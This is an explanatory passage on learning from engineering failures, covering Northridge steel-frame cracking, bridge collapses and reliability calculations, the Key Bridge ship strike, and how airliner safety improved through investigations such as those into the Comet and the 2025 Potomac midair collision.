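A Holiday Inn in Van Nuys, built in 1966, fared worse. Its columns had too few ties. The San Fernando earthquake cracked the building slightly, and workers filled the cracks with epoxy. The repair restored the columns but added no ties, and in the 1994 earthquake they failed so badly that engineers had to prop up the building.

### The steel frames that cracked

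Northridge also damaged buildings with welded steel moment frames, which most engineers thought were among the safest. In these frames, rigid joints between the horizontal beams and the vertical columns keep the building from swaying too far, so it needs no diagonal braces or solid walls. Because steel is very ductile, engineers expected the beams to bend permanently near their ends in a severe earthquake and absorb the energy, while the joints held.

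A steel beam is shaped like a capital I. In the standard joint, builders welded its top and bottom plates, called flanges, directly to the column and used bolts to attach the upright part that connects them. Engineers at Berkeley published laboratory tests in 1972 that seemed to show the joint worked. Hamburger explains in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* that by 1988 the code required this joint unless the engineer proved that another would perform adequately. The alternative also had to be designed for forces 25 percent higher.

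After the Northridge earthquake, workers at the half-built Getty museum noticed cracks in the exposed joints. At Santa Clarita's city hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Most cracks started at the weld between the column and the beam's bottom flange. Some continued into the column and tore out a scoop of steel, and a few cut all the way across the column. Many of the buildings looked fine from outside, so inspectors had to remove ceilings and fireproofing to find the damage.

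At first people thought the damage was almost universal. The *Project Description* of the SAC Joint Venture, the research partnership that investigated the damage, counted more than 200 cracked buildings. Later work showed that inspectors had often mistaken old welding flaws for earthquake damage. Of the nearly 200 buildings that Los Angeles ordered owners to inspect, none had collapsed, about a third had real damage, and roughly 30 accounted for more than 90 percent of that damage.

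The investigators found several causes, and they made one another worse:

- **The shape of the joint.** Stress concentrated at the welds. The thick steel around them also kept the most stressed metal from stretching, as the American Institute of Steel Construction explains in a conference preview, AISC (2014).
- **Bigger beams.** To save labour, designers used fewer rigid joints, so each one carried more force.
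- **Faster welding.** Builders had switched to a quicker method that sometimes left welds more prone to cracking, and inspectors often missed the flaws.
- **Stronger steel.** Mills had started to deliver stronger steel than designers assumed.

Steel that is stronger than the designer assumed can weaken a building by overloading its welds. Suppose a beam's flange has a cross-section of 10 square inches, and the designer assumes that the steel starts to stretch permanently at 36,000 psi. The flange would then pull on its weld with a force of about 360,000 pounds before stretching. If the steel actually holds until 50,000 psi, the pull reaches 500,000 pounds, and the weld may snap before the beam bends.

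The joint that cracked in 1994 differed somewhat from the one that had passed tests in 1972. The beams, welds and steel had all changed, but engineers still relied on the old results. Some of the early tests had also shown signs of trouble. Inspectors found a few cracks after the 1971 earthquake and again after one in 1989, but nobody understood their significance or told the rest of the profession. Engineers grew more confident as the frames repeatedly went through moderate shaking with no apparent damage. None of the engineers interviewed for SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* had expected brittle failure.

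An emergency change removed the joint from the code and required designers to prove any replacement by testing. FEMA paid for most of a six-year, $12 million research programme, which ran hundreds of tests on steel samples and large assemblies and thousands of computer analyses. In a typical test, a machine pushes a full-size beam and column back and forth through increasingly large angles. For frames in the most dangerous areas, American standards now require a joint to survive a sway of 0.04 radians, about six inches in a 13-foot storey, and keep at least 80 percent of its strength. One successful design deliberately weakens the beam by trimming its flanges a short way out from the column, so that the beam bends there before the force on the weld gets too high.

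The programme also led to new specifications for steel and welding, and to a list of approved joints that designers can use without testing each one again. Northridge had exposed the flaw, but engineers needed laboratory tests to find out which joints would work. Hamburger could only say that the new rules would "hopefully" do much better in future large earthquakes.

### A good code on paper

Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Turkey on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 50,000 people there. Turkey had a modern seismic code, revised in 1998, 2007 and 2018. Yet engineers who examined the ruins found weak concrete and columns with too few ties, faults the code had long prohibited.

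Enforcement was poor. Until 2019 a builder could choose and pay the private firm that inspected the work, much as steamboat owners had paid their inspectors under the American law of 1838. The government also offered amnesties. In 2018 owners could pay a fee to legalize a building that broke the rules, without having an engineer check that it was safe.

Many of the buildings that collapsed predated the modern rules, and in some places the ground shook harder than the code assumed. But newer buildings fell too, including a luxury block in Antakya that was about ten years old, where hundreds of people died. In much of southern Turkey, the rules were good but construction was poorly checked. Californian schools did better than neighbouring buildings under nearly the same design rules because someone checked the work.

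### Decades between tests

The ladder company in the earlier example learned of its corroded pins within a year because customers climbed the ladders every day, but builders put up welded steel frames for about thirty years before a strong earthquake shook many of them at once. By then, thousands of buildings across the United States had these frames, including hospitals and emergency command centres. Under Hamburger's guide, owners could choose whether to upgrade them unless a local law required it.

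Older types of building have stayed in use even longer. Turner counted about 25,000 unreinforced brick buildings still in use in California in 2004, seventy years after the Riley Act. The state also has an estimated 40,000 concrete buildings from before 1980. After the Northridge earthquake, a task force recommended that Los Angeles require owners to strengthen such buildings, but the city took more than two decades to impose that requirement. The state eventually set a deadline for schools, but even there owners did not finish replacing or strengthening the pre-1933 buildings until 1977. By 2002, a state survey had found that another 7,537 school buildings from the first decades of the Field Act needed a detailed check.

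California became safer partly because of its building code, but also because it grew and built mostly in wood. Californians have built more than 10 million buildings since 1933, over six times the number that stood then, and well over 95 percent of the state's buildings have wooden frames, which rarely collapse completely. Luck also helped keep death tolls down. The Northridge earthquake killed about 60 people, but it struck before dawn, when offices and shopping-centre garages were nearly empty. Of the significant Californian earthquakes that the Seismic Safety Commission lists from 1900 to 2003, only one struck while schools were in session, a magnitude 5.3 earthquake at Daly City in 1957. School buildings built under the Field Act have done well in much stronger earthquakes, but none of those struck while children were inside.

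## Why do bridges rarely fall, and why do some still fall?

A bridge carries heavy loads from the day it opens, whereas a building in California may stand for decades before a severe earthquake tests it. Engineers can also predict most of a bridge's loads. They know roughly what steel, trucks and trains weigh, so they can calculate the forces before construction and add a safety margin. Many famous collapses involved something the engineers had left out of the calculation.

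### Putting a number on the margin

For much of the twentieth century, American engineers designed bridges much as ASME's code treated boilers, by requiring a bridge's strength to exceed the expected load by a fixed factor. Code writers chose the factors by judgment. Few bridges fell, so the factors were evidently large enough, but nobody could say how safe they made a bridge, because safety also depends on how much strength and load vary. If steel differs from batch to batch and some trucks are overloaded, a weak girder may one day have to carry an unusually heavy load, even if the average margin is large.

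The modern American code is based on the reliability index, which takes this variation into account:

index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically are from their mean. The index is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and a margin of zero, where the load equals the strength.

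Jay Puckett and Joshua Steelman calculated it for a concrete girder in ASPIRE's *Example Factor Calibration Calculations for Platoon Permit Loads* (2024). Their figures measure bending, in thousands of foot-pounds:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the girder | 1,715 | 137.2 |
| Load from the bridge's own weight | 259 | 25.9 |
| Load from the asphalt | 56 | 14.0 |
| Load from traffic | 664 | 132.8 |

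The three loads add up to 979, which leaves an average margin of 736. The margin's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard deviations, or 193.2. Dividing 736 by 193.2 gives an index of 3.81. On the bell-shaped normal curve, a value falls at least 3.81 standard deviations below the mean about 7 times in 100,000, and that is the girder's probability of failure. An index of 3.5 gives about 2 in 10,000. If the traffic load varied only half as much, the same girder would have an index of about 4.7 and a failure probability of roughly one in a million.

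The formula is exact only when strength and load both follow the normal curve. For other cases, *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) recommends having a computer draw random strengths and loads many times and count how often the load exceeds the strength.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes the code, aims for an index of 3.5. This corresponds to a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year life, or 2.7 in a million per year (AASHTO, 2010). The target came from past practice rather than first principles. The engineer Dennis Mertz explained in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that the code's developers analysed a sample of bridges designed under the older rules, found that their average failure probability was about 2 in 10,000, and adopted that figure. The theory made safety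 more uniform across new bridges.

These probabilities describe a single girder, so they don't predict how many bridges will fall. In most bridges, the neighbouring girders take over some of the load when one begins to give way. Mertz noted that some short bridges have a calculated probability as high as 6 in 100, yet engineers don't consider them unsafe. Foundations, by contrast, fail about ten times as often as theory predicts, according to research cited in GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007).

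The calculation also depends on its assumptions. The code's developers had no reliable data on American trucks, so they used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. Kulicki and colleagues report that the developers also had to assume that owners would maintain every bridge at its original strength and that trucks would not get heavier. No formula covers a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Joachim Scheer collected cases for his book *Failed Bridges* and found hardly any that more detailed calculation would have prevented, according to a review by the blogger Happy Pontist (2010).

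### Four collapses

In December 1879 a storm blew the highest spans of the Tay Bridge in Scotland and a passenger train into the river, killing everyone aboard. A court of inquiry blamed cross-bracing that was too weak for the gale. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have hit the bridge that night, according to the engineer Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004). British officials later told designers to allow for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and engineers built the nearby Forth Bridge to look as if no storm could move it. Researchers have since studied enlarged photographs of the wreckage and argued that passing trains had already cracked the Tay Bridge's iron fittings through metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading. If so, the inquiry's diagnosis was incomplete, but designers still needed to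 allow for stronger winds.

The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 of the 86 workers on it. It was a cantilever bridge, in which arms reach out from the piers to meet over the water, and its main span of 1,800 feet was to make it the longest of its type in the world. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet, but the designers did not promptly recalculate the bridge's own weight. By the time they learned that it was well above their estimate, workers had already fabricated much of the steel, and Cooper accepted the higher stress from the extra weight.

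The extra weight was especially dangerous for the members in compression. A long steel bar can buckle sideways when squeezed, at a much lower stress than it takes to tear the metal by pulling. Engineers had little experience with compression members this large. Workers saw some of these members bending before the collapse. Cooper never visited the site, and his warning to add no more load came too late. A royal commission criticized the company for running the project in a disorganized way. The replacement bridge had far heavier compression members.

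The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in 1940, four months after it opened, but nobody died. The bridge could withstand the steady push of a wind much stronger than the 42-mile-per-hour wind that destroyed it. But its deck was so light and narrow that it began to twist, and the twisting changed the airflow in a way that added energy to the motion. Engineers call this aeroelastic motion. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* reports that the span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and that its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that bridge's deck.

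Engineers had once known about this danger. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied earlier suspension bridges that the wind had wrecked, and he added stiff trusses and diagonal cables to protect his own. These worked so well that later designers forgot their purpose and gradually left them out. Several bridges of the 1930s swayed noticeably, which should have been a warning. After 1940, engineers tested models of long bridges in wind tunnels, and the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge had stiffening trusses.

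The Silver Bridge, between West Virginia and Ohio, fell during the evening rush on 15 December 1967 and killed 46 people. It hung from chains of eyebars, steel bars with a hole at each end for a connecting pin. Each link had only two bars side by side, so when one broke, the other could not hold, and the suspended spans and towers came down within about a minute. The design was not fail-safe, so the failure of one part could bring down the whole bridge. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that corrosion and repeated stress had enlarged a crack in one bar over 40 years. The engineers who designed the bridge in 1927 did not know that this could happen to such steel, according to the findings quoted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*.

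Congress responded in 1968 by ordering national standards for bridge inspection. These took effect in 1971 and normally required an inspection every two years. The code assumes that bridges are maintained, and inspections help make that true. Yet they probably would not have saved the Silver Bridge, because nobody could have found the crack without taking the joint apart. Officials closed a similar bridge upstream and later demolished it.

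### A collapse every thirty years?

In 1977 two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, suggested that the worst bridge failures follow a pattern. Engineers introduce a new type of bridge cautiously, and it works. Their successors make it longer and lighter, and each success makes them more confident. Eventually somebody extends the type beyond the range its designers understood, and it falls. Petroski later popularized the idea, along with their observation that such collapses had come about thirty years apart:

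| Year | Bridge | Type | What designers had neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed iron girder | Beams buckling sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compression members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Motion caused by wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

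Sibly and Walker wrote that these designers had followed accepted methods but introduced "a new type of behaviour" without realizing it. A factor that hardly mattered in a small bridge became critical in a large one. The simplest example is a structure's own weight. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight grows eightfold but the cross-section that carries it grows only fourfold, so the stress doubles. AISC (2006) traces this problem to Galileo, who described large ships and obelisks that broke after builders scaled up smaller versions that had worked.

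The Dee Bridge shows how engineers can rely on past success instead of analysis. The government inspector disliked its combination of cast-iron beams and wrought-iron ties, but he all but admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. Designers had thought of the ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties squeezed and bent the beams. The steel frames that cracked at Northridge had a similar history. Builders had enlarged the beams but still relied on tests of smaller ones. Boeing had the same kind of trouble with the 737 MAX, an airliner stretched from a 1960s design.

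The thirty-year interval is much less convincing. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, but the pattern uses only five dates, which give four intervals. Brady notes that they offered the timing as "a point for discussion" rather than a serious observation. Sibly had also set out to study failures caused by extending existing designs, so his cases cannot show that most bridges fall for that reason. The Silver Bridge is not among them, although it fell only three years before the box girders. Even the Tay Bridge is a doubtful case, because Petroski concedes that none of its individual spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major accidents and found some kind of human error to be the dominant reason. That may include extending a design too far, but it also includes carelessness.

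Based on the theory, Petroski expected another major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. No such bridge fell then. He instead proposed two footbridges as the predicted failure, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed alarmingly under crowds. They fit the theory's mechanism well. Each walker pushes slightly sideways, and when the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The Paris bridge's builders had tested it with 150 people dancing before it opened, but it still swayed on opening day. However, the London bridge reopened after engineers modified it, and counting a wobble as a collapse makes the prediction much easier to fulfil.

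After a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". If seven years late counts, seven years early should count too, and the window then covers about half of every thirty-year cycle. He later excluded Minneapolis because undersized connecting plates caused the collapse and no new kind of behaviour was involved. A cable-stayed bridge did collapse in Genoa in 2018, killing 43 people, but neither the date nor the mechanism matched his prediction. The bridge dated from 1967, and investigators blamed corroded cables.

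Modern cable-stayed bridges may have survived because engineers acted on the warnings. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, cables swung sideways by as much as four feet until engineers fitted dampers, devices that absorb the motion. The owners of several other bridges made similar repairs. These repairs may be a good example of learning from near misses, or the bridges may never have been close to falling. To judge how dangerous it is to stretch a design, we would need to know how many designs engineers have stretched just as far without trouble, and Sibly and Walker's list of collapses does not include those.

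### The ships that outgrew the bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore stayed much the same while the ships passing under it grew larger. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali*, 984 feet long, lost power and struck one of the piers beside the shipping channel. Much of the bridge fell, and six road workers died. Police had stopped traffic less than a minute earlier. A loose signal wire caused the power failure, according to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

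Engineers already had a method for estimating this danger. In 1980 a ship had brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people. The NTSB called for design standards, 11 states and the federal government paid for research, and AASHTO published a guide in 1991. Its main method, set out in NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), multiplies five quantities for each pier and each class of ship:

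- the number of ships that pass in a year
- the chance that a ship goes off course
- the chance that an off-course ship hits the pier
- the chance that the impact brings down the bridge
- a factor that allows for anything shielding the pier.

The sum of the results is the expected number of collapses per year. When NTSB investigators did the calculation for the Key Bridge after it fell, they got 0.0029, or about one in 340. AASHTO's limit for a critical bridge is one in 10,000, so the risk was almost 30 times the limit. Over fifty years of such traffic, the chance of a collapse would be about 14 percent. But ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge in 2023, so the average risk per passage was below one in a million. People could have watched ships pass safely for decades without learning that the bridge was in danger.

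The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the calculation. AASHTO recommended it for bridges built before 1991, but neither AASHTO nor the federal highway agency could require it. Routine inspections did not make up for the missing calculation, because their purpose was to look for deterioration. In May 2023 inspectors found that the piers had not deteriorated, the bridge was in satisfactory condition, and its pier protection was in working order.

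Soon after the bridge opened in 1977, a container ship about a tenth of the *Dali*'s weight lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender around the pier stopped the ship but was destroyed, and workers rebuilt it to the original design. This near miss showed that the fender could protect the pier from a ship of that size, but not that it could stop one as heavy as the *Dali*.

The authority still says that the *Dali* was solely at fault for the collapse and that the bridge complied with its federal permits, CBS News reported. The loose wire explains why the ship hit the pier, but the bridge fell because the pier was weak, and the NTSB named the lack of protection as a contributing cause. A calculation would have shown officials that they had a decision to make, though to prevent the collapse Maryland would also have had to pay for protection or restrict the ships. Replacing the bridge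 will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

The NTSB identified another 68 bridges whose owners had not assessed them against recent ship traffic. They included the Golden Gate Bridge and even the new Sunshine Skyway, which has heavy pier protection. Some of these bridges may be safe. In July 2026 the owner of Michigan's Mackinac Bridge reviewed a study that put its risk of collapse below AASHTO's limit (The Mining Journal, *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse*, 2026). Two months later the Coast Guard warned that larger ships were increasing the risks to American ports (Schuler, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*, 2026). A bridge that passes the assessment today could therefore fail it in twenty years, even if it is still just as strong.

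## How did airliners become so safe?

Aviation has close to ideal conditions for learning from failures. Airlines fly thousands of copies of a few designs, whereas Maryland had only one Key Bridge. They made almost 39 million flights in 2025, so a fault that causes trouble once in a million flights shows up about every nine days. Flight recorders usually survive a crash, and investigators can compare the wreckage with identical aircraft still flying.

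### Thirty-nine times safer

Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, measures the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or an attack. MIT News' *Study* lists the worldwide figures that he and Jan Reig Torra calculated:

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
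| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade. At the latest rate, someone who took one flight every day could expect to fly for about 37,000 years before dying on one.

IATA (2026), the main airline trade association, reported one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Figures for single years are much less informative. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 4 fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from 10 in 2024, so the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one crash in India killed 260 people. IATA, which includes a wider range of flights, counted 8 fatal accidents in 2025, up from 7 in 2024.

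The risk also depends on where people fly. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. From 2018 to 2022, about one boarding in 80 million ended in death in each of the two safer groups. In the remaining countries, the risk was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

### A Comet in a water tank

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. It flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold in much more pressure. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then let it relax.

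On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. The experts had little wreckage to examine and guessed that fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland's engineers made about fifty modifications to cover fire and other possibilities before anyone had established the cause, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another one broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

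Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate, and engineers at a government laboratory in Farnborough put the fuselage of a complete Comet in a tank. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, while hydraulic jacks flexed the wings. They used water, as the boiler inspectors of 1852 had, so that the cabin would not explode and destroy the evidence if it failed. After a little over 3,000 flights, about 1,800 of them simulated, the cabin tore open beside an escape hatch. The cause was metal fatigue, which also cracked the eyebar of the Silver Bridge. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy raised much of the Comet that had crashed off Elba after 1,290 flights, and investigators found a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening in its roof.

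De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes. A section of cabin had lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, which seemed to leave an ample margin. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its normal pressure to check its strength. That had permanently stretched the metal around the corners of the openings, making it more resistant to fatigue. The cabins that carried passengers had never been pumped to that pressure, so they were less resistant to fatigue than the test section.

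The Comet inquiry changed how engineers designed and tested airliners. Manufacturers began to run a complete airframe through simulated flights faster than any airline could fly real ones, so that cracks would appear in the test airframe before they appeared in service. American regulators changed their rules in 1956 to accept fail-safe design as an alternative to proving a part's fatigue life. In a fail-safe fuselage, for example, straps around the skin stop a crack from spreading, and neighbouring parts carry the load until an inspector finds the damage.

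Fail-safe design needed correcting too. In 1977 a cargo Boeing 707 lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia, although the structure was meant to be fail-safe. A crack had grown unnoticed, and the part that should have taken over the load could not hold it. The next year American regulators introduced damage tolerance rules, which require manufacturers to calculate how fast a crack would grow and schedule inspections to catch it in time.

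### Collisions and near misses

The Comet crashes taught engineers something new, but the collision over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956 mostly persuaded politicians to pay for technology that engineers already had. A TWA airliner and a United airliner had left the controlled airways, so under the rules at the time each crew was responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. All 128 people aboard the two planes died. A controller had known that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and would cross the same area, but it was not his job to warn them.

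Radar had existed since before the Second World War, but it covered little of American airspace. After the collision, Congress paid for more radar. In 1958, after two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

A crash in 1974 showed that nobody was collecting much of what pilots knew about hazards. On 1 December, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could safely descend to 1,800 feet. The controller assumed they would stay high enough to clear the ground. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way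 and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report near misses. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began to run the system. NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally doesn't penalize a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. NASA has since received about two million reports.

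Those reports are useful for finding hazards, but they don't reliably measure how common each one is. If reports of a confusing runway sign double, pilots may be misreading it twice as often, or a union newsletter may have reminded them to file reports.

### Investigators who don't punish

The same concern about punishment shapes crash investigations. International rules dating from 1951 state that an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots who expect to be prosecuted have good reason to say little, as do manufacturers facing lawsuits to defend their designs. American law therefore bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in suits for damages. Courts and police can still make their own inquiries, so the protection is only partial.

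Investigators also need to be independent of the regulator, because it may have helped cause the accident. The FAA approves designs, certifies airlines and runs air traffic control, so it has made decisions about almost every flight that crashes. In the mid-1970s Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The drawback of this separation is that the NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA decides whether to require them, and it has to consider what they cost.

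The NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions take part in its investigations as "parties" and supply experts, because few outsiders know a particular engine as well as the people who built it. But the board does the analysis and determines the cause itself.

Many countries don't complete the accident investigation reports that international rules require. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the required reports for accidents between 2019 and 2023. The figure for Africa was 19 percent. IATA puts a growing number of accidents in a category called "other" because nobody has published enough information to classify them.

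### Learning without waiting for crashes

As crashes became rarer, American airlines had fewer to learn from. In 1996, one crash off Long Island and another in Florida killed a total of 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal.

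The team's analysts broke past accidents down into the problems that had contributed to them, then estimated how much of the risk each proposed fix would remove. For example, if a certain kind of crash makes up 20 percent of the risk, a new warning device would prevent 60 percent of those crashes, and 90 percent of aircraft will carry it, the device should remove about 11 percent of the total risk (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9). These estimates let the team rank very different measures, from cockpit equipment to pilot training.

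Later the industry turned to precursors, events that often come before a particular kind of accident. For example, an aircraft that is too fast or too high shortly before landing is more likely to run off the runway. Airlines were already downloading data from the recorders on ordinary flights, and from 2007 the FAA ran a programme that pooled such data with pilots' reports. Analysts could then find an airport where cockpit alarms repeatedly warned of nearby hills, and the approach could be changed before an aircraft hit one.

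The team reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but some of that decline might have happened without its work. If the American risk would have halved anyway, as the worldwide risk did in most decades, 50 percent of it would have remained in 2008. Only 17 percent remained, which is about two-thirds lower than the trend alone would have produced. This estimate is uncertain because one large crash can change a decade's total, and a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, just after the period measured, killing 50 people. But American passenger airlines then had no comparable crash for almost sixteen years, which is hard to attribute to luck.

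### What else made flying safer?

The switch from piston engines to jets would have made flying much safer even if engineers had learned little from crashes, because jet engines have fewer moving parts and fail far less often. But jets already carried most airline passengers by 1968, when Barnett's figures start, so the switch explains little of the 39-fold improvement since then, although jet engines themselves kept improving.

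Pilots now practise engine failures and other emergencies in simulators, without real danger. In 1967, a Delta crew rehearsing a landing in a real airliner with two engines throttled back crashed in New Orleans, killing 19 people, 13 of them on the ground. Navigation also improved, with better radar, satellite positioning and alarms that warn of rising ground.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) tries to measure what newer aircraft designs contribute by comparing generations of jets. The ten-year average has been between 0.12 and 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for the third generation and about 0.04 for the fourth. In fourth-generation jets, computers interpret the pilot's commands and prevent manoeuvres that could stall or overstress the aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this protection with helping to cut fatal accidents from loss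 of control by 91 percent compared with the third generation.

The comparison is useful because both generations flew in the same years, under much the same air traffic control. But Airbus pioneered this protection in airliners and has a commercial interest in the result. Richer airlines, which have better training and use better airports, may also be more likely to fly newer jets. And Airbus left out the 2025 crash in India of a Boeing 787, a recent design, because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

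Testing before service also prevents many failures. Engineers bend a new airliner's wing until it carries at least one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. They run an engine at full power and blow off a fan blade to check that the casing will contain it. They use theory to decide which loads to apply, and they have added tests in response to past accidents.

That makes it hard to divide the credit. Engineers were already developing ground-proximity alarms when TWA 514 crashed, and the FAA ordered airlines to install them soon afterwards. Collision-avoidance computers had an even longer history, but Congress made them compulsory only after collisions over California in 1978 and 1986. In both cases the technology came largely from research, and crashes led the government to require it. Barnett suggests a mixture of new technology, extensive training and rigorous work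 by bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB.

The gap between countries suggests that how people operate and supervise aircraft matters a great deal. Airlines around the world buy from the same few manufacturers, so design alone can hardly explain a 36-fold difference in risk. National aviation authorities averaged 69 percent in ICAO's audits in 2025, and one of their greatest weaknesses was resolving safety problems they had already identified.

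### Fifteen thousand warnings

The United States has one of the world's best aviation safety records, but it had the same weakness. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, making it the deadliest American air accident since 2001.

A helicopter route ran along the Potomac River, under the path of airliners landing on one of the airport's runways. At one point on the route, a helicopter flying at the maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The FAA relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the airliners, much as the crews over the Grand Canyon in 1956 had been responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

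The FAA had plenty of data on how this was working. In an urgent report six weeks after the collision, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. From 2011 to 2024, airliners and helicopters also came close enough to trigger a collision-avoidance command to climb or descend at least once a month, on average. In more than half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted height.

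A manager could take thousands of close encounters without a collision as a sign that pilots were good at avoiding one another, or that the airport was relying on luck about twice a month. To find out which was true, someone had to examine the encounters and determine what had kept the aircraft apart.

According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA did not adequately manage the risk of a collision and failed to act on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew too high.

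Several defences failed together on the night of the collision. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, described them to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, although enough staff were on duty to split the work. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to another runway, but because of poor reception they didn't hear the word "circling". About 17 seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the key words. The crew said they could see the jet, and he accepted that. Homendy noted that pilots' promises to keep clear had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when one was going wrong.

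The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the helicopter's altitude limit. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off. The airliner's collision-avoidance computer worked as designed, but it doesn't issue manoeuvre instructions so close to the ground.

The NTSB's independence from the FAA mattered here, because an agency investigating itself might have blamed only the helicopter crew or the controller. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failures to review the route and to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see one another.

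The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" in September 2026. The board uses that label when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn the crew. The board had recommended it before the collision. It calculated that a system using these signals could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

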